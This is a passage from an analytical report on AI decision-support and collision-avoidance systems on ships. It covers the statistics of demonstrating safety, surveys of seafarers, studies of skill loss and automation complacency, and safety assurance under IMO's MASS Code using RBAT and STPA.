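Suppose that 100 ships with the system sail for a year without a collision. The upper bound on their collision rate is then 3/100, or one collision in 33 ship-years. Suppose also that ships without the system have one collision in 500 ship-years. That figure is invented, since the real one varies with the type of ship, the route and the definition of a collision. The result is still consistent with the system making collisions almost 15 times as frequent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 500 takes 1,500 ship-years without a collision, which is 15 years for 100 ships or 375 years for Japan's four, and Prism Courage's half-voyage provided about a twentieth of one ship-year.

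A safe system could easily fail this test.

| True collision rate with the system | Expected collisions in 1,500 ship-years | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 ship-years (no change) | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 (half) | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 5,000 (a tenth) | 0.3 | 74% |

A system that halves the risk would therefore fail this test more than three times out of four. After one collision, the fleet would need about 2,370 ship-years in total to reach the same bound. So the first serious collision of a ship with such a system will provide little evidence about whether the system is worse than an ordinary watch, though investigators may learn a lot from how it happened.

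Showing an improvement takes much longer. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 ship-years with the system and as many without it. The software would change during such a study. Orca AI regularly updated its product remotely even during the Suzaku project, so the early data from a long study would come from versions no longer in use.

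### Close encounters in place of collisions

Collisions are so rare that researchers often count close encounters instead. Even the Dover Strait has only about 1.2 collisions a year, according to Rawson and Brito in *A Critique of the Use of Domain Analysis*. Researchers usually draw a "ship domain" around each vessel, the water its navigator wants to keep clear, and count how often another vessel enters it.

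Detecting a change in close encounters takes far less data. If a ship has 20 a year and the system halves that number, fewer than two and a half ship-years of data in each group would be enough to detect the change if encounters were independent of each other. Encounters cluster in certain straits and seasons, so more data would be needed, but a fleet of 100 ships could still provide enough in months.

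That answer would be about encounters. To get from there to collisions takes one more step:

collisions = encounters × chance that an encounter becomes a collision

Engineers call the probability that an encounter ends in a collision the causation probability. IALA's *Probabilistic Collision and Grounding Analysis* describes a related method, which takes the number of collisions there would be if every ship sailed blindly and multiplies it by a causation probability. Automation could easily change this probability as well as the number of encounters. In an invented example, a fleet has 10,000 close encounters a year and one in 20,000 ends in a collision, which makes one collision every two years. With a new decision-support system, the fleet has only 6,000 encounters a year, but one in 10,000 ends in a collision. Collisions therefore rise by 20 per cent even though encounters fall by 40 per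 cent.

This could happen if the software mostly prevented encounters that officers would have handled well anyway, such as those with large ships that transmit on AIS. A larger share of the remaining encounters would then involve small boats that are hard to detect, and the officer might look out of the window less. The theory predicts this same reliance, but anyone who counted only encounters would see a success.

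Rawson and Brito used ship-tracking data from around the continental United States to test the link between encounters and past collisions. The strength of the link varied with vessel type and the size of the area examined. They also describe two consultancies that used forms of this method to assess the same British wind farm. One predicted that collisions would rise by 50 per cent, from about one in six years to one in four, while the other predicted a rise of 2.2 per cent, from one in 47 years to one in 46. Because the method leaves so much to the analyst's choice, a seller who decides what distance counts as "close" after seeing the data has a good chance of finding a flattering result.

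The data have a more basic flaw when the same system both warns the officer and counts the encounters. If it misses a wooden fishing boat, the officer gets no warning and the boat is not counted. The statistics then leave out the cases in which relying on the system does the most harm. AIS receivers on shore would give a count independent of the seller, but they would also miss the boat if it does not transmit.

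Comparing a fleet before and after installation can mix the system's effect with those of other changes. A ship fitted in winter may have fewer encounters by summer because there is less fog. Another may move from a crowded strait to an ocean route. At Seaspan, managers coached the captains during the same period. Because fitting a large fleet takes time, the ships still waiting can serve as a comparison group. If the owner drew lots for the order of installation, and the system recorded encounters for a few months before showing the officers any alerts, differences in routes and seasons would tend to even out. Coaching half the captains in each group would then separate the effect of coaching from that of the alerts. Such a study would add little to the cost of the rollout, and it is disappointing that nobody appears to have published one.

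### Managers watching the bridge

Systems that help officers supervise a ship also let managers ashore supervise those officers. In a Singapore trial described by NYK (2026), a ship sent live operating data and video ashore. Japan's programme has built two shore centres that can each monitor several ships at once. Seaspan's managers worked from recorded manoeuvres.

Data from ships in service can reveal habits that would otherwise come to light only after an accident. Solong's master routinely sailed with the watch alarm off, and a manager who saw that in the records could have stopped it months before the collision. Captains can also learn from a close pass that ended well, which might otherwise go unmentioned. The discussions with pilots suggest that the data can also help a captain who thinks a pilot cuts a corner too closely, because twenty recorded tracks make a stronger case than one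 memory.

The main objection is that managers may judge officers by a poor measure. Du and colleagues explain in *Improving Near Miss Detection* that a sharp turn can look like a late reaction to danger but may be a planned change of course. A measure based on sharp turns may also miss the small, early turn of a careful navigator. Passing distance has a similar weakness, because half a mile can be too close on the open sea but ample in a harbour approach.

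Officers who know what limit their managers use may also steer to meet it. If the limit is one mile, an officer might make an awkward turn to pass at 1.1 miles when holding course would have been clearer to the other ship. The COLREGs require the officer to judge the situation, and a manager who reviews it the next day already knows how it ended. If the recordings lead to punishment, crews will have a reason to switch the system off or to stop reporting mistakes that the sensors did not detect. Seaspan recognises good captains as well as correcting others, which should make this less likely, but it would help if owners and crews agreed in advance what the recordings may be used for.

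The recordings could also test some of the predictions about complacency. If they include officers' responses to alerts, a year of recordings from a fleet the size of Seaspan's could probably show whether officers respond more slowly as they get used to the system.

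## What seafarers report, and what is known about skill loss

Recordings from ships in service can show how officers handle traffic while the software is running, but not what they think of it or how well they would manage without it. Researchers have done a fair amount of work asking officers for their views, but very little testing of how they perform with the software switched off.

### What officers say about an assistant

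*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it. About half of the 66 were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 had spent more than six years at sea.

Each respondent played a master who reaches the bridge after the officer has waited too long to call. They looked at chart and AIS images of an encounter and wrote down what they noticed and what they would do. Then they saw the images again with advice from a "maritime assistant", which showed its decision and how much speed and rudder had counted towards it. One scenario was a simple encounter, while the other had four more ships, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. The researchers prepared the assistant's advice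 themselves, without working software, and made sure it was correct.

On a five-point scale, the typical respondent mildly disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but was neutral on whether it deserved trust. Scores barely differed between the simple scenario and the crowded one. The assistant performed equally well in both, so the survey can't show whether officers adjust their trust to a system's performance.

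Respondents also tended to disagree that they had changed their intentions after seeing the advice. Most had already assessed the situation correctly, so the advice largely repeated what they had just written, and their answers are little evidence that they would resist bad advice. In the Chalmers simulator, where AIM's suggestions often differed from the navigator's own plan, some navigators probably did change their plans.

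The written comments are more informative than the scores. Several were about junior officers. One respondent thought the assistant would give young officers "confidence in making the safest decision", while another feared that "Junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own". Both could be right, and it would be worrying if junior officers became confident without learning to judge traffic. Others feared that the officer of the watch would stop thinking, that faulty sensors or GPS spoofing would produce wrong advice, and that the bridge would get more alarms. The sample of 66 showed no sign that older respondents were less open to the technology than younger ones.

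### Wider surveys and the STEER report

In a 2025 survey by the maritime software company Marcura and the research firm Thetius, 82 per cent of maritime professionals were optimistic about AI in the industry, but nearly two-thirds worried that relying on it too much could erode skills and judgement (The Maritime Executive, *Study*, 2025). The respondents were not all seafarers, so some were judging other people's skills.

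Attitudes look much more hostile in a 2018 survey by Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions. Of almost 1,000 maritime professionals in a dozen countries, 84 per cent considered automation a threat to seafaring jobs, and 85 per cent thought that uncrewed, remotely controlled ships threatened safety at sea. The 2018 safety question concerned ships with nobody on board, whereas the Antwerp respondents were judging a tool that leaves the officer in charge, so the difference does not show that attitudes have since softened.

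The Nautical Institute's *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward* concludes that technology often shifts risk instead of removing it. The report is the first from STEER, a project on how technology affects seafarers. The institute, a professional body for mariners, runs STEER with the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation.

Part of the evidence is a review of 471 casualties between 2005 and 2025, summarised in the institute's press release *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (The Maritime Executive, 2026). In 43.1 per cent of the cases, at least one human-factor cause related to equipment or working conditions. Technology was the direct cause in only 35 cases, or about 7 per cent. Of those 35, 89 per cent also involved failures of safety management and 77 per cent involved inadequate resources. Crews misused, misunderstood or ignored a system more often than hardware failed.

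These figures are a reason to examine how owners introduce equipment as well as the equipment itself. However, the press release gives no figure for the other 436 cases for comparison, and 89 per cent would be unremarkable if investigators find safety-management failures in nearly every casualty. Like any count of accidents, the review also leaves out accidents the technology prevented.

According to The Nautical Institute, seafarers don't resist technology as such. They complain of systems that are hard to use, controls that differ from ship to ship, too many alarms and too little time to learn the equipment. In an interview, The Nautical Institute's *STEER Project* (2026), the project's leaders add that seafarers are wary of live cameras and recordings on the bridge. Owners who want to coach captains from such recordings will have to address this concern. STEER is to run for two and a half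 years and includes a worldwide survey, which the institute announced in *We call on seafarers worldwide to share their views*.

### Three kinds of loss

None of these surveys measured skill. Officers who train juniors are well placed to notice a decline, but they may also remember their own generation as better than it was.

"Skill loss" also covers three separate problems. An experienced officer's skill may fade because software now does the work. To measure this, researchers need to test the same officers repeatedly without the software. A new officer may never acquire the skill, as Bainbridge feared would happen to operators who came after those with manual experience. To find out whether new officers are learning less, researchers need to compare people who trained with and without the software. Officers of any age may also be unable to judge when to distrust the system, which researchers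 can test by giving them a mixture of good and bad advice.

### Few tests of mariners

Very few researchers have tested mariners' skills over time. In an older simulator experiment, merchant marine cadets took a course in watchkeeping, and assessors rated them in six skill areas during a 30-minute simulated watch. The cadets had improved by the end of the course, but their skills had declined nine months later. A refresher after six months reduced the loss in some areas. The experiment doesn't show that automation speeds up skill loss, and a cadet's new skills may fade faster than those of an officer with ten years' practice.

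Smith found a similar decline among 36 people who had learned in a virtual environment how to escape from an offshore installation. After six to nine months, some had trouble remembering the routes and procedures and needed retraining. People seldom practise emergency escapes, so the result probably applies more to recovering from a blackout than to keeping an ordinary watch.

The best data on practice come from the US Navy. Cunha and Dearth (2019), in *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency*, analysed the simulator scores of 164 randomly chosen junior officers from 61 ships. All were "officers of the deck", the navy's equivalent of officers of the watch. Those who had spent more days on the bridge and completed more special manoeuvres, such as anchoring, scored higher. How long ago they had taken a course in managing the bridge team made no significant difference, but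 the data on this were limited.

Participation was compulsory, so the results don't depend on who volunteered. They are consistent with practice building skill, although captains may also give more bridge time to officers who are already good. New officers had to compete for watches because the navy had taken on more of them than its ships had posts for. Decision-support software could similarly limit practice, even with an officer on every watch, if it resolves most encounters before the officer has to think about them.

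Sextant use, a skill that technology replaced long ago, gives some idea of how far skills can decline. In *An Exploratory Study to Measure Sextant Technical Skills*, Leclerc and Obeng (2026) tested 34 seafarers, from cadets to captains, on the instrument, which navigators use to find their position from the sun and stars. All had learned to use it during training. Only one could match all nine parts to their names, and 13 matched fewer than five. Ten handed back a blank sheet when asked which errors a navigator can correct by adjusting the instrument, and all 34 declined to adjust a real one.

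The scores had no clear link to age, rank or how often people said they used a sextant, but a test of 34 people would reveal only a strong one. Because Leclerc and Obeng tested each person once, they could not tell who had forgotten the skill and who had never properly learned it. About 85 per cent of the seafarers agreed that digitalisation and automation would affect sextant skills, yet 79 per cent thought the STCW training requirements were adequate for a more automated bridge.

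If supervising machinery erodes skills, engineers should have been the first to lose theirs, because ships have had unattended engine rooms for sixty years. In the commentary *Smarter Ships*, Morgan (2026) describes engine rooms where human presence has diminished, but no one seems to have tested whether today's engineers are worse than their predecessors at diagnosing faults by ear and touch.

### Airline pilots

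Aviation researchers have studied skill loss more closely. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots flew with the autopilot in one condition, by hand with the computer's steering commands available in another, and with only their basic instruments in the third.

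The pilots were still good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft, even those who said they rarely practised. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to build a picture of the situation, rely on it and keep it up to date.

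Collision avoidance depends heavily on that kind of picture. An officer has to keep track of several ships, work out which of them matters and predict where each will be in ten minutes. If the result carries over, officers who rely on software may become slower at deciding where to steer even if they still steer well by hand, and owners who test only ship handling would miss the decline.

The parallel with airline pilots has limits. The researchers had no scores from the start of the pilots' careers, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Ship's officers may also be less protected against skill loss than airline pilots, who face regular checks in simulators. An officer can usually renew a certificate every five years by showing 12 months' sea service, and that time counts in full even if software handled every encounter with other ships.

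Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they stay actively engaged while the automation flies. On a bridge, that would mean the officer works out each encounter mentally while the software does the same. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow for an officer who is bored on a night watch.

### Doctors who worked with AI

The most direct measurement of people's performance before and after they used AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres began routinely using software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction.

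| | Before the doctors used AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000, a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

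The comparison ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so the decline appeared within a few months. That seems too fast for such experienced doctors to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. It is more likely that they had got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, and so searched less actively. Romańczyk, who was surprised by the result, also suspects over-reliance (Rogelberg, 2025). Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it could also form within a single tour of duty at sea.

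The study had no comparison group of doctors who did not use AI during the same months. The researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex, but a heavier workload or some other change at the centres could still explain part of the fall.

The doctors' task resembles keeping a look-out more than choosing a manoeuvre, because they search a moving scene for small objects that software usually marks. An officer who moves from a ship with a detection camera to one without might therefore search less well for a while. The main difference is that a decline of the same size at sea could go unnoticed for years. The doctors found an adenoma in about one patient in four, so a lapse showed up in the figures within months, but an officer may keep hundreds of watches without meeting a boat that the radar has missed.

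### Skills that officers never acquire

No study seems to have compared officers who trained on ships with collision-avoidance software with officers who trained without it. How much the software could hinder training depends on how many encounters cadets still work through themselves. To use invented numbers, a cadet who needs 500 encounters to become competent and meets five a day would need 100 days at sea. If software resolved four out of five before the cadet had to think, it would take 500 days, which is longer than the year of sea service that cadets normally complete before their first certificate.

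Software might also help teach cadets. A cadet who chooses a turn and immediately sees the simulated result gets clearer feedback than real encounters usually give. Supporters of Orca AI's system describe it as a training aid that can reinforce good practice for everyone, according to The Maritime Executive. Whether the software helps or hinders learning probably depends on whether cadets have to choose a turn before they see its suggestion.

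Learning when to distrust the system is harder, because good software gives officers few examples of failure. Suppose an officer has 1,000 encounters a year. If the system gives bad advice in one encounter in 1,000, the officer has a 37 per cent chance of going a whole year without seeing any. At one in 10,000, the chance is 90 per cent. Some bad advice will also do no harm because the other ship gives way, so the officer may never realise it was bad. Officers will then mostly learn from experience at sea that the system is right. The Storfjorden and Newcastle experiments tested people on a single occasion, so they can't show how the ability to spot an error changes with months of use.

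### Remedies and the evidence for them

Owners could try several remedies. None has been through a trial on ships with decision support, so the evidence for them is indirect.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Nearest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual watches | Fading skills, and skills never acquired | Navy officers with more bridge time scored higher | A trial that gives some officers more practice than others |
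| Failure drills | Not knowing when to distrust the system | More people noticed a compass fault after a five-minute video on automation bias | A trial of the drills, with tests weeks later |
| Judging before seeing the advice | All three problems | Antwerp respondents judged first and rarely changed their minds | A comparison group that saw the advice first |
| Simulator refreshers | Fading skills | A refresher reduced some of the cadets' losses | Evidence on how often officers need them |

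A manual watch would be more useful if the autopilot stayed on and the collision advice were hidden because, judging by the airline pilots, steering by hand is the skill least likely to fade. The software could run in the background and sound an alarm only if a ship came dangerously close, which would limit the risk of practising in real traffic. Owners would be tempted to schedule these watches on the open ocean, where they are safest but officers would practise very little. Moderate traffic in good visibility would be a better compromise. Even one manual watch in ten would let an officer who stands two watches a day practise every five days.

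*A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, an opinion article by Tsipursky, contains the most detailed proposal for failure drills. An instructor shows the trainee a reassuring summary from a watchkeeping system, then an observation that conflicts with it. The trainee has to explain the summary's claims, which evidence would confirm or contradict them, what remains unknown and when to call the master. Tsipursky offers no trial data, but the exercise is inexpensive and would have suited the officers of the Royal Majesty, who explained away several such observations.

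Drills should include cases where the system is right and the conflicting observation is wrong. Otherwise trainees will learn to always reject the advice. Indiscriminate distrust is also dangerous, as the unnecessary takeovers in Storfjorden showed.

Asking officers to judge first would give them practice in every encounter. The display could hide its proposal until the officer had entered a course or a minute had passed. In the crossing encounter worked through earlier, waiting one minute before the 30-degree turn reduces the passing distance by about a tenth of a mile. That is acceptable there but not in a sudden close encounter, when the advice should appear at once. The delay also reduces the time saved, which owners may not accept.

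Committing to a plan could also make officers defend it against better advice, much as some of the Chalmers navigators dismissed AIM when it disagreed with them early on. The Antwerp survey can't show whether this happens, because the respondents' plans mostly agreed with the advice.

Simulator refreshers have the most support, because researchers have at least tested them on people learning maritime skills. It is much less clear how often to hold them. Bottenheft (2019), writing about underwater helicopter escape training, notes that evidence on the interval between refreshers is scarce. Skill in carrying out sequences of steps, such as those in a drill, fades faster than skill in problem solving. The Newcastle participants and the Viking Sky engineers both had trouble with such sequences.

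Short, frequent practice on board may therefore suit the steps for taking over from a failed system, while practice in handling difficult traffic needs a full simulator ashore. It would be convenient to hold the simulator session when officers renew their certificates every five years. But the cadets had lost some of their skill within nine months, and even if experienced officers keep theirs several times as long, five years could be too long.

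## How a system is shown to be safe enough

A watchkeeping system has no accident records before ships use it, and afterwards it would take thousands of ship-years of records to show that it is safe. An owner who wants approval therefore has to make a claim about the system's safety, break it down into smaller claims and supply evidence for each. Engineers call this safety assurance.

Suppose an owner argues that a cargo ship's bridge can safely be empty at night on the open ocean. This is true only if the system detects the vessels that matter, calls the officer early enough and keeps the ship safe in the meantime, and if the officer can then handle the situation. Radar trials could provide evidence about detection, and unannounced night calls about the officer. The argument also fails if two safeguards that look separate depend on the same thing, which is much harder to notice than a single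 false claim.

### From concept to certificate

The MASS Code sets out IMO's procedure for examining such an argument. It covers functions that software performs without human intervention, even on a ship with a crew, if the flag state finds that existing rules do not fit. A tool that only advises will usually not need this procedure, but the Code counts analysing information as a "control action", so an advisory tool that assesses collision risk by itself could arguably be covered too.

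| Step | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design | A concept of operations, a first risk assessment and a draft of the requirements the ship will have to meet |
| Preliminary approval | A full risk assessment, the division of tasks between people and software, a list of departures from existing rules, and a test plan |
| Testing | Results from simulations, component tests and full-scale trials |
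| Final approval | The final design and a summary of why it is as safe as a conventional ship |
| Operation | New assessments when something relevant changes |

The steps may overlap, and the applicant revises the documents as the design develops. The concept of operations is the basis for all of them. For the empty bridge, it would describe which parts of the voyage the arrangement covers, what the software does during those parts, where the officer is and what triggers a call.

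The test plan has to cover faults and the ship's response to them, as well as wrong and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing. Testing such inputs might have saved the Royal Majesty from grounding, because its autopilot accepted invalid positions that arrived in a format its designers had not expected. Simulations can come first but should not replace full-scale trials. A flag state may issue a provisional certificate for a limited area and period, so the ship can operate with extra safeguards during the trials.

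If the equipment or the original assumptions change in a way that alters the concept of operations, the applicant repeats the affected part of the risk assessment. The Code also calls for an additional survey after major modifications, which may include software updates that affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. This will burden suppliers that update their products remotely every few weeks, but it is justified because an update can improve detection on average and still make it worse for one kind of boat. Officers can also change an assumption without a software update. If the safety argument assumed a safe distance of one mile, an officer who sets it to half a mile is no longer operating the system as the flag state approved it.

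### Staying inside the envelope

The operational envelope states the conditions within which the ship may use its autonomous functions. IMO suggests limits on such things as wind, visibility, water depth and the number of ships within six nautical miles. An envelope for the empty bridge might look like this, with invented limits:

| Condition | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Area | At least 50 miles from land, outside traffic lanes and known fishing grounds | To avoid small boats |
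| Traffic | No more than two vessels within 12 miles | To keep encounters simple |
| Weather | Visibility above five miles, waves below two and a half metres | To keep cameras and radar effective |
| Equipment | AIS, thermal camera, call system and at least one of two radars working | To keep separate means of detection |
| People | A rested officer within five minutes of the bridge | To make a takeover possible |

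If one radar fails, the ship is in a "degraded state" under the Code, but it is still within its envelope and may carry on. If the second radar also fails, the ship is outside its envelope and must enter a fallback state, which might mean slowing down and calling the officer. If the ship cannot reach or hold that state, the crew turns to a contingency plan.

The applicant has to define fallback states in advance, test them and show that they do not themselves create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state. Repeating an unanswered call to the officer at a higher volume would not count as a second independent fallback, because both calls depend on the same person responding.

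Under the Code, each system should also detect whether it is still within its design limits. A system can measure the wind or detect that a radar has stopped, but it cannot detect that it has missed a boat. When it misses one, it registers a clear sea and a ship within its limits, so no fallback begins. The limits can protect against a missed boat only by keeping the ship away from places where it is likely to meet boats that the system could miss. Those places are hard to identify because many small boats do not transmit on AIS and are missing from the traffic data.

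### As safe as which ship?

IMO's benchmark is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The Code gives no figure for it and leaves the applicant and the flag state to agree on the criteria.

When a system is compared with a conventional ship, it is unclear whether that ship should be assumed to follow the rules. Solong's master was alone on the bridge with the watch alarm off, and a modest detection system could easily improve on that. The better comparison is with a ship that keeps the watch the rules require, since otherwise every badly run ship would lower the standard for its replacement.

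As with unattended engine rooms, an arrangement that ships use only in easy conditions can look safer than it is, so it should be compared with a crewed bridge in the same waters and conditions.

Nobody has good figures for how safe a crewed bridge is. The Code deals with this by combining a risk assessment with a list of requirements, and a ship that satisfies both is accepted. This makes approval possible, but it relies on expert judgement instead of measurement. It would be more direct to test an ordinary watch and the new arrangement on the same hazards and compare the results. The ordinary watch might do worse than its defenders expect, given that only nine of the 60 navigators in the Newcastle experiment noticed the drifting compass before the alarm.

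### RBAT: counting independent safeguards

The Code refers to several risk assessment methods, including the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned from DNV to help national administrations analyse preliminary designs. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) sets out the tool's 19 steps.

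In RBAT, analysts rate each hazard by how often the ship meets the conditions that make it dangerous, how bad the worst outcome would be, and how many effective safeguards there are. Each safeguard must work regardless of what caused the problem and be independent of whatever has already failed. Analysts do not normally estimate how often software will fail. A design error can go unnoticed until a particular combination of inputs triggers it, so past failures are a poor guide to future ones.

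Kvinnesland and colleagues work through a case in which an operator ashore supervises an autonomous ship. The ship has no valid voyage plan, chooses an arbitrary course and may run aground.

| Safeguard | Counted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The navigation software recognises the invalid plan and holds the ship's position | Yes, as a built-in check | It catches some faults but not all |
| A grounding and collision avoidance system prompts the software to turn away or hold position | Yes | It detects the danger separately |
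| The operator sees the danger on camera, radar or chart and intervenes | Yes | It uses another means of detection |
| An ECDIS alarm prompts the operator, and the software holds position if the operator does not respond | No | It may fail for the same reason as the avoidance system |

The ship also has a joystick, direct control of the thrusters and an emergency stop, but the analysts do not count these as protection because they help only after someone has noticed the problem. The analysts do count one built-in check and two independent safeguards. They rate this protection "high" but the remaining risk "medium", so the owner must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The risk may be acceptable if the same situation would be equally risky on a normally crewed ship.

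Under this approach, the rating for protection drops by one level in many scenarios if the operator waits for an alarm instead of continuously comparing radar, cameras and charts, because an operator who waits cannot find a problem that set off no alarm. In the voyage-plan case, waiting would remove the third safeguard in the table and reduce the rating from "high" to "medium". An operator asleep in a cabin while the bridge is empty is in the same position as one who waits for an alarm.

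RBAT also highlights the risk to small craft. A five-knot speed limit in a harbour might make a collision with another ship damaging rather than deadly, but a collision at that speed could still kill people in a rowing boat. A kayak may not appear on radar, in which case a radar-based collision alarm would not sound. Kvinnesland and colleagues point out that the remaining risk may therefore be higher for kayaks than for ships, even if the ship meets far fewer kayaks.

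The main weakness of RBAT is that it gives little weight to differences in how reliable safeguards are. By default, a safeguard that fails once in ten attempts adds as much to the rating as one that fails once in 500, if the analysts judge both to be effective. For safeguards that rely on people, the analysts look for obstacles such as misleading information, too little time or skills that training is unlikely to maintain. This list is useful, but it omits the possibility that a supervisor has stopped checking because the system is usually right. If there is doubt, RBAT recommends analysing the operator's task in more detail.

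### STPA: when nothing has broken

Another method the Code refers to is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed to address accidents that can happen even when every component works as intended. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then maps who or what controls each part of the system and the instructions they give. For each instruction, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe and why that might happen. The answers become design requirements.

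When the bridge is empty, one important instruction is the system's call to the officer. The hazard is that the ship comes too close to another vessel while nobody is in control.

| How the call can be unsafe | How it might happen | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It does not come | A radar filter removes a boat's echo along with the echoes from waves | Call the officer when the sea makes small boats hard to detect, even if the screen is clear |
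| It comes when nobody needs it | The system reports ships that will pass five miles away | Limit the number of needless calls per night |
| It comes too late | The system waits until it is certain of the other ship's course | Set the timing by how long officers really take |
| It stops too soon | The officer silences it in the cabin and falls asleep again | Continue until the officer takes control on the bridge |

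The filter in the table is working as intended when it removes weak, scattered echoes, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts could miss this hazard. RBAT uses a similar list of questions, but the analyst then counts safeguards, whereas in STPA the analyst looks for causes and requirements.

The method applies to people too. A woken officer might take control while the software is already making a safe turn, or hand control back before the encounter is over. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) surveyed 100 studies in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* and found that operators' unsafe actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. The studies mostly concern remote operators, but an officer on call faces the same kind of handover.

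STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. It can show that a design lacks a necessary requirement, but it can't show that the ship is as safe as a conventional one. An applicant could sensibly use STPA to find the hazards and RBAT to judge the protection against them, and then test the assumptions that matter most.

### Why multiplying can mislead

The empty bridge shows how a safety argument can go wrong through simple arithmetic. Suppose that the system fails to detect 1 in 1,000 of the vessels that need attention, and that 1 in 100 of its calls fail to bring an officer to the bridge. An applicant might treat these as two layers of protection and multiply:

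1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

But the system calls the officer only about vessels it has detected, so a missed vessel gets past both layers at once.

| What happens | Share of vessels | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses the vessel | 0.1% | Nobody |
| The system detects the vessel but the call fails | About 1% | Only the software, if it can steer |
| The system detects the vessel and the officer comes | About 98.9% | The officer |

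If the software can only raise the alarm, nobody deals with about 1 vessel in 91, roughly 1,100 times the rate the applicant calculated. If the software can also steer around every vessel it detects, the failure rate falls to 1 in 1,000. Even a perfectly reliable alarm could not reduce it further, because the remaining failures are vessels the system doesn't detect.

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards is correct only if the second is as likely to work when the first has failed as at other times. A thermal camera with its own connection to the alarm might meet this condition. If the rest of the system misses 1 vessel in 1,000 and the camera independently misses 1 in 50, the two together miss 1 in 50,000. But if rain or a small hull makes the camera miss 30 per cent of the vessels that the rest of the system misses, the two together miss about 1 in 3,300.

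An officer on the bridge is also a second means of detection, and even a complacent officer has some value. If the system alone missed 1 vessel in 1,000 and the officer overlooked half of those, the combined miss rate would be 1 in 2,000.

The average also hides differences between vessels. Suppose the system misses 1 in 10,000 large ships and 1 in 10 small unlit boats, and that these boats make up 1 per cent of the vessels it meets. It then misses about 1 in 900 vessels overall, close to the figure above, but about 90 per cent of the missed vessels are small boats. An applicant should therefore report detection rates for each type of vessel and each kind of weather.

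Proving those rates takes a lot of data. By the same arithmetic as for a clean collision record, the system would have to detect about 3,000 vessels in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000. A ship could collect that many sightings of large vessels in ordinary service, but not of unlit boats, partly because the look-out who checks the system would miss some of them too. Testers would have to put such boats in the water and record how often, and at what range, the system detects them.

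### How many minutes are left

Detection also has to come early enough. The time available is:

minutes = 60 × distance in miles / closing speed in knots

If the system detects a ship at 12 miles, closing at 30 knots, the officer has 24 minutes before the ships meet. An unlit boat detected at three miles, closing at 20 knots, leaves nine minutes. An unhurried takeover needs 20 minutes by the earlier estimate, so the officer has four minutes to spare with the ship but is 11 minutes short with the boat.

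In the boat's case, an officer who needs five minutes to reach the bridge arrives with four minutes left and eyes not yet used to the dark. If the system takes two minutes to identify a faint echo as a boat, the officer has only two minutes left. The detection and the call would both count as successes, although neither would do much to prevent a collision.

Slowing down gives the officer limited extra time. If the closing speed dropped to ten knots at once, the nine minutes would become 18, but a large ship travels a considerable distance before it loses that much speed. To give the officer 20 minutes at 20 knots, the system would have to detect the boat at 6.7 miles. If it can detect the boat at no more than three miles, the closing speed could not exceed nine knots, which few owners would accept for an ocean crossing.

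That leaves the software to turn the ship by itself, as in the earlier fishing-boat example. The owner has to prove that the software chooses a safe turn from poor data about a small target. Evidence that officers respond quickly to calls would add almost nothing to the argument in this case.

### Testing the people as well as the software

IMO expects the crew to have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over, and to be able and prepared to do so at any time. The Code does not define ample time in minutes. It calls for remote operators to take part in testing the system in real-case scenarios before certification, but that clause does not mention officers on board. On a crewed ship, those officers supervise the system, so the tests should include them too.

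| What to test | How | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Call officers without warning at different hours and time them until they make a sound decision | The slowest responses exceed the time available |
| Detection of planted failures | Hide a vessel from the display or make a compass drift | Officers notice less than those on an ordinary watch |
| Alert load | Count every call and alarm for several weeks | Calls interrupt most nights, or officers start to ignore them |
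| Fatigue | Record sleep and repeat the takeover tests late in a tour of duty | Officers sleep no better than ordinary watchkeepers, or respond more slowly |
| Months of use | Repeat the same tests after three, six and 12 months | Officers check less or handle encounters less well |

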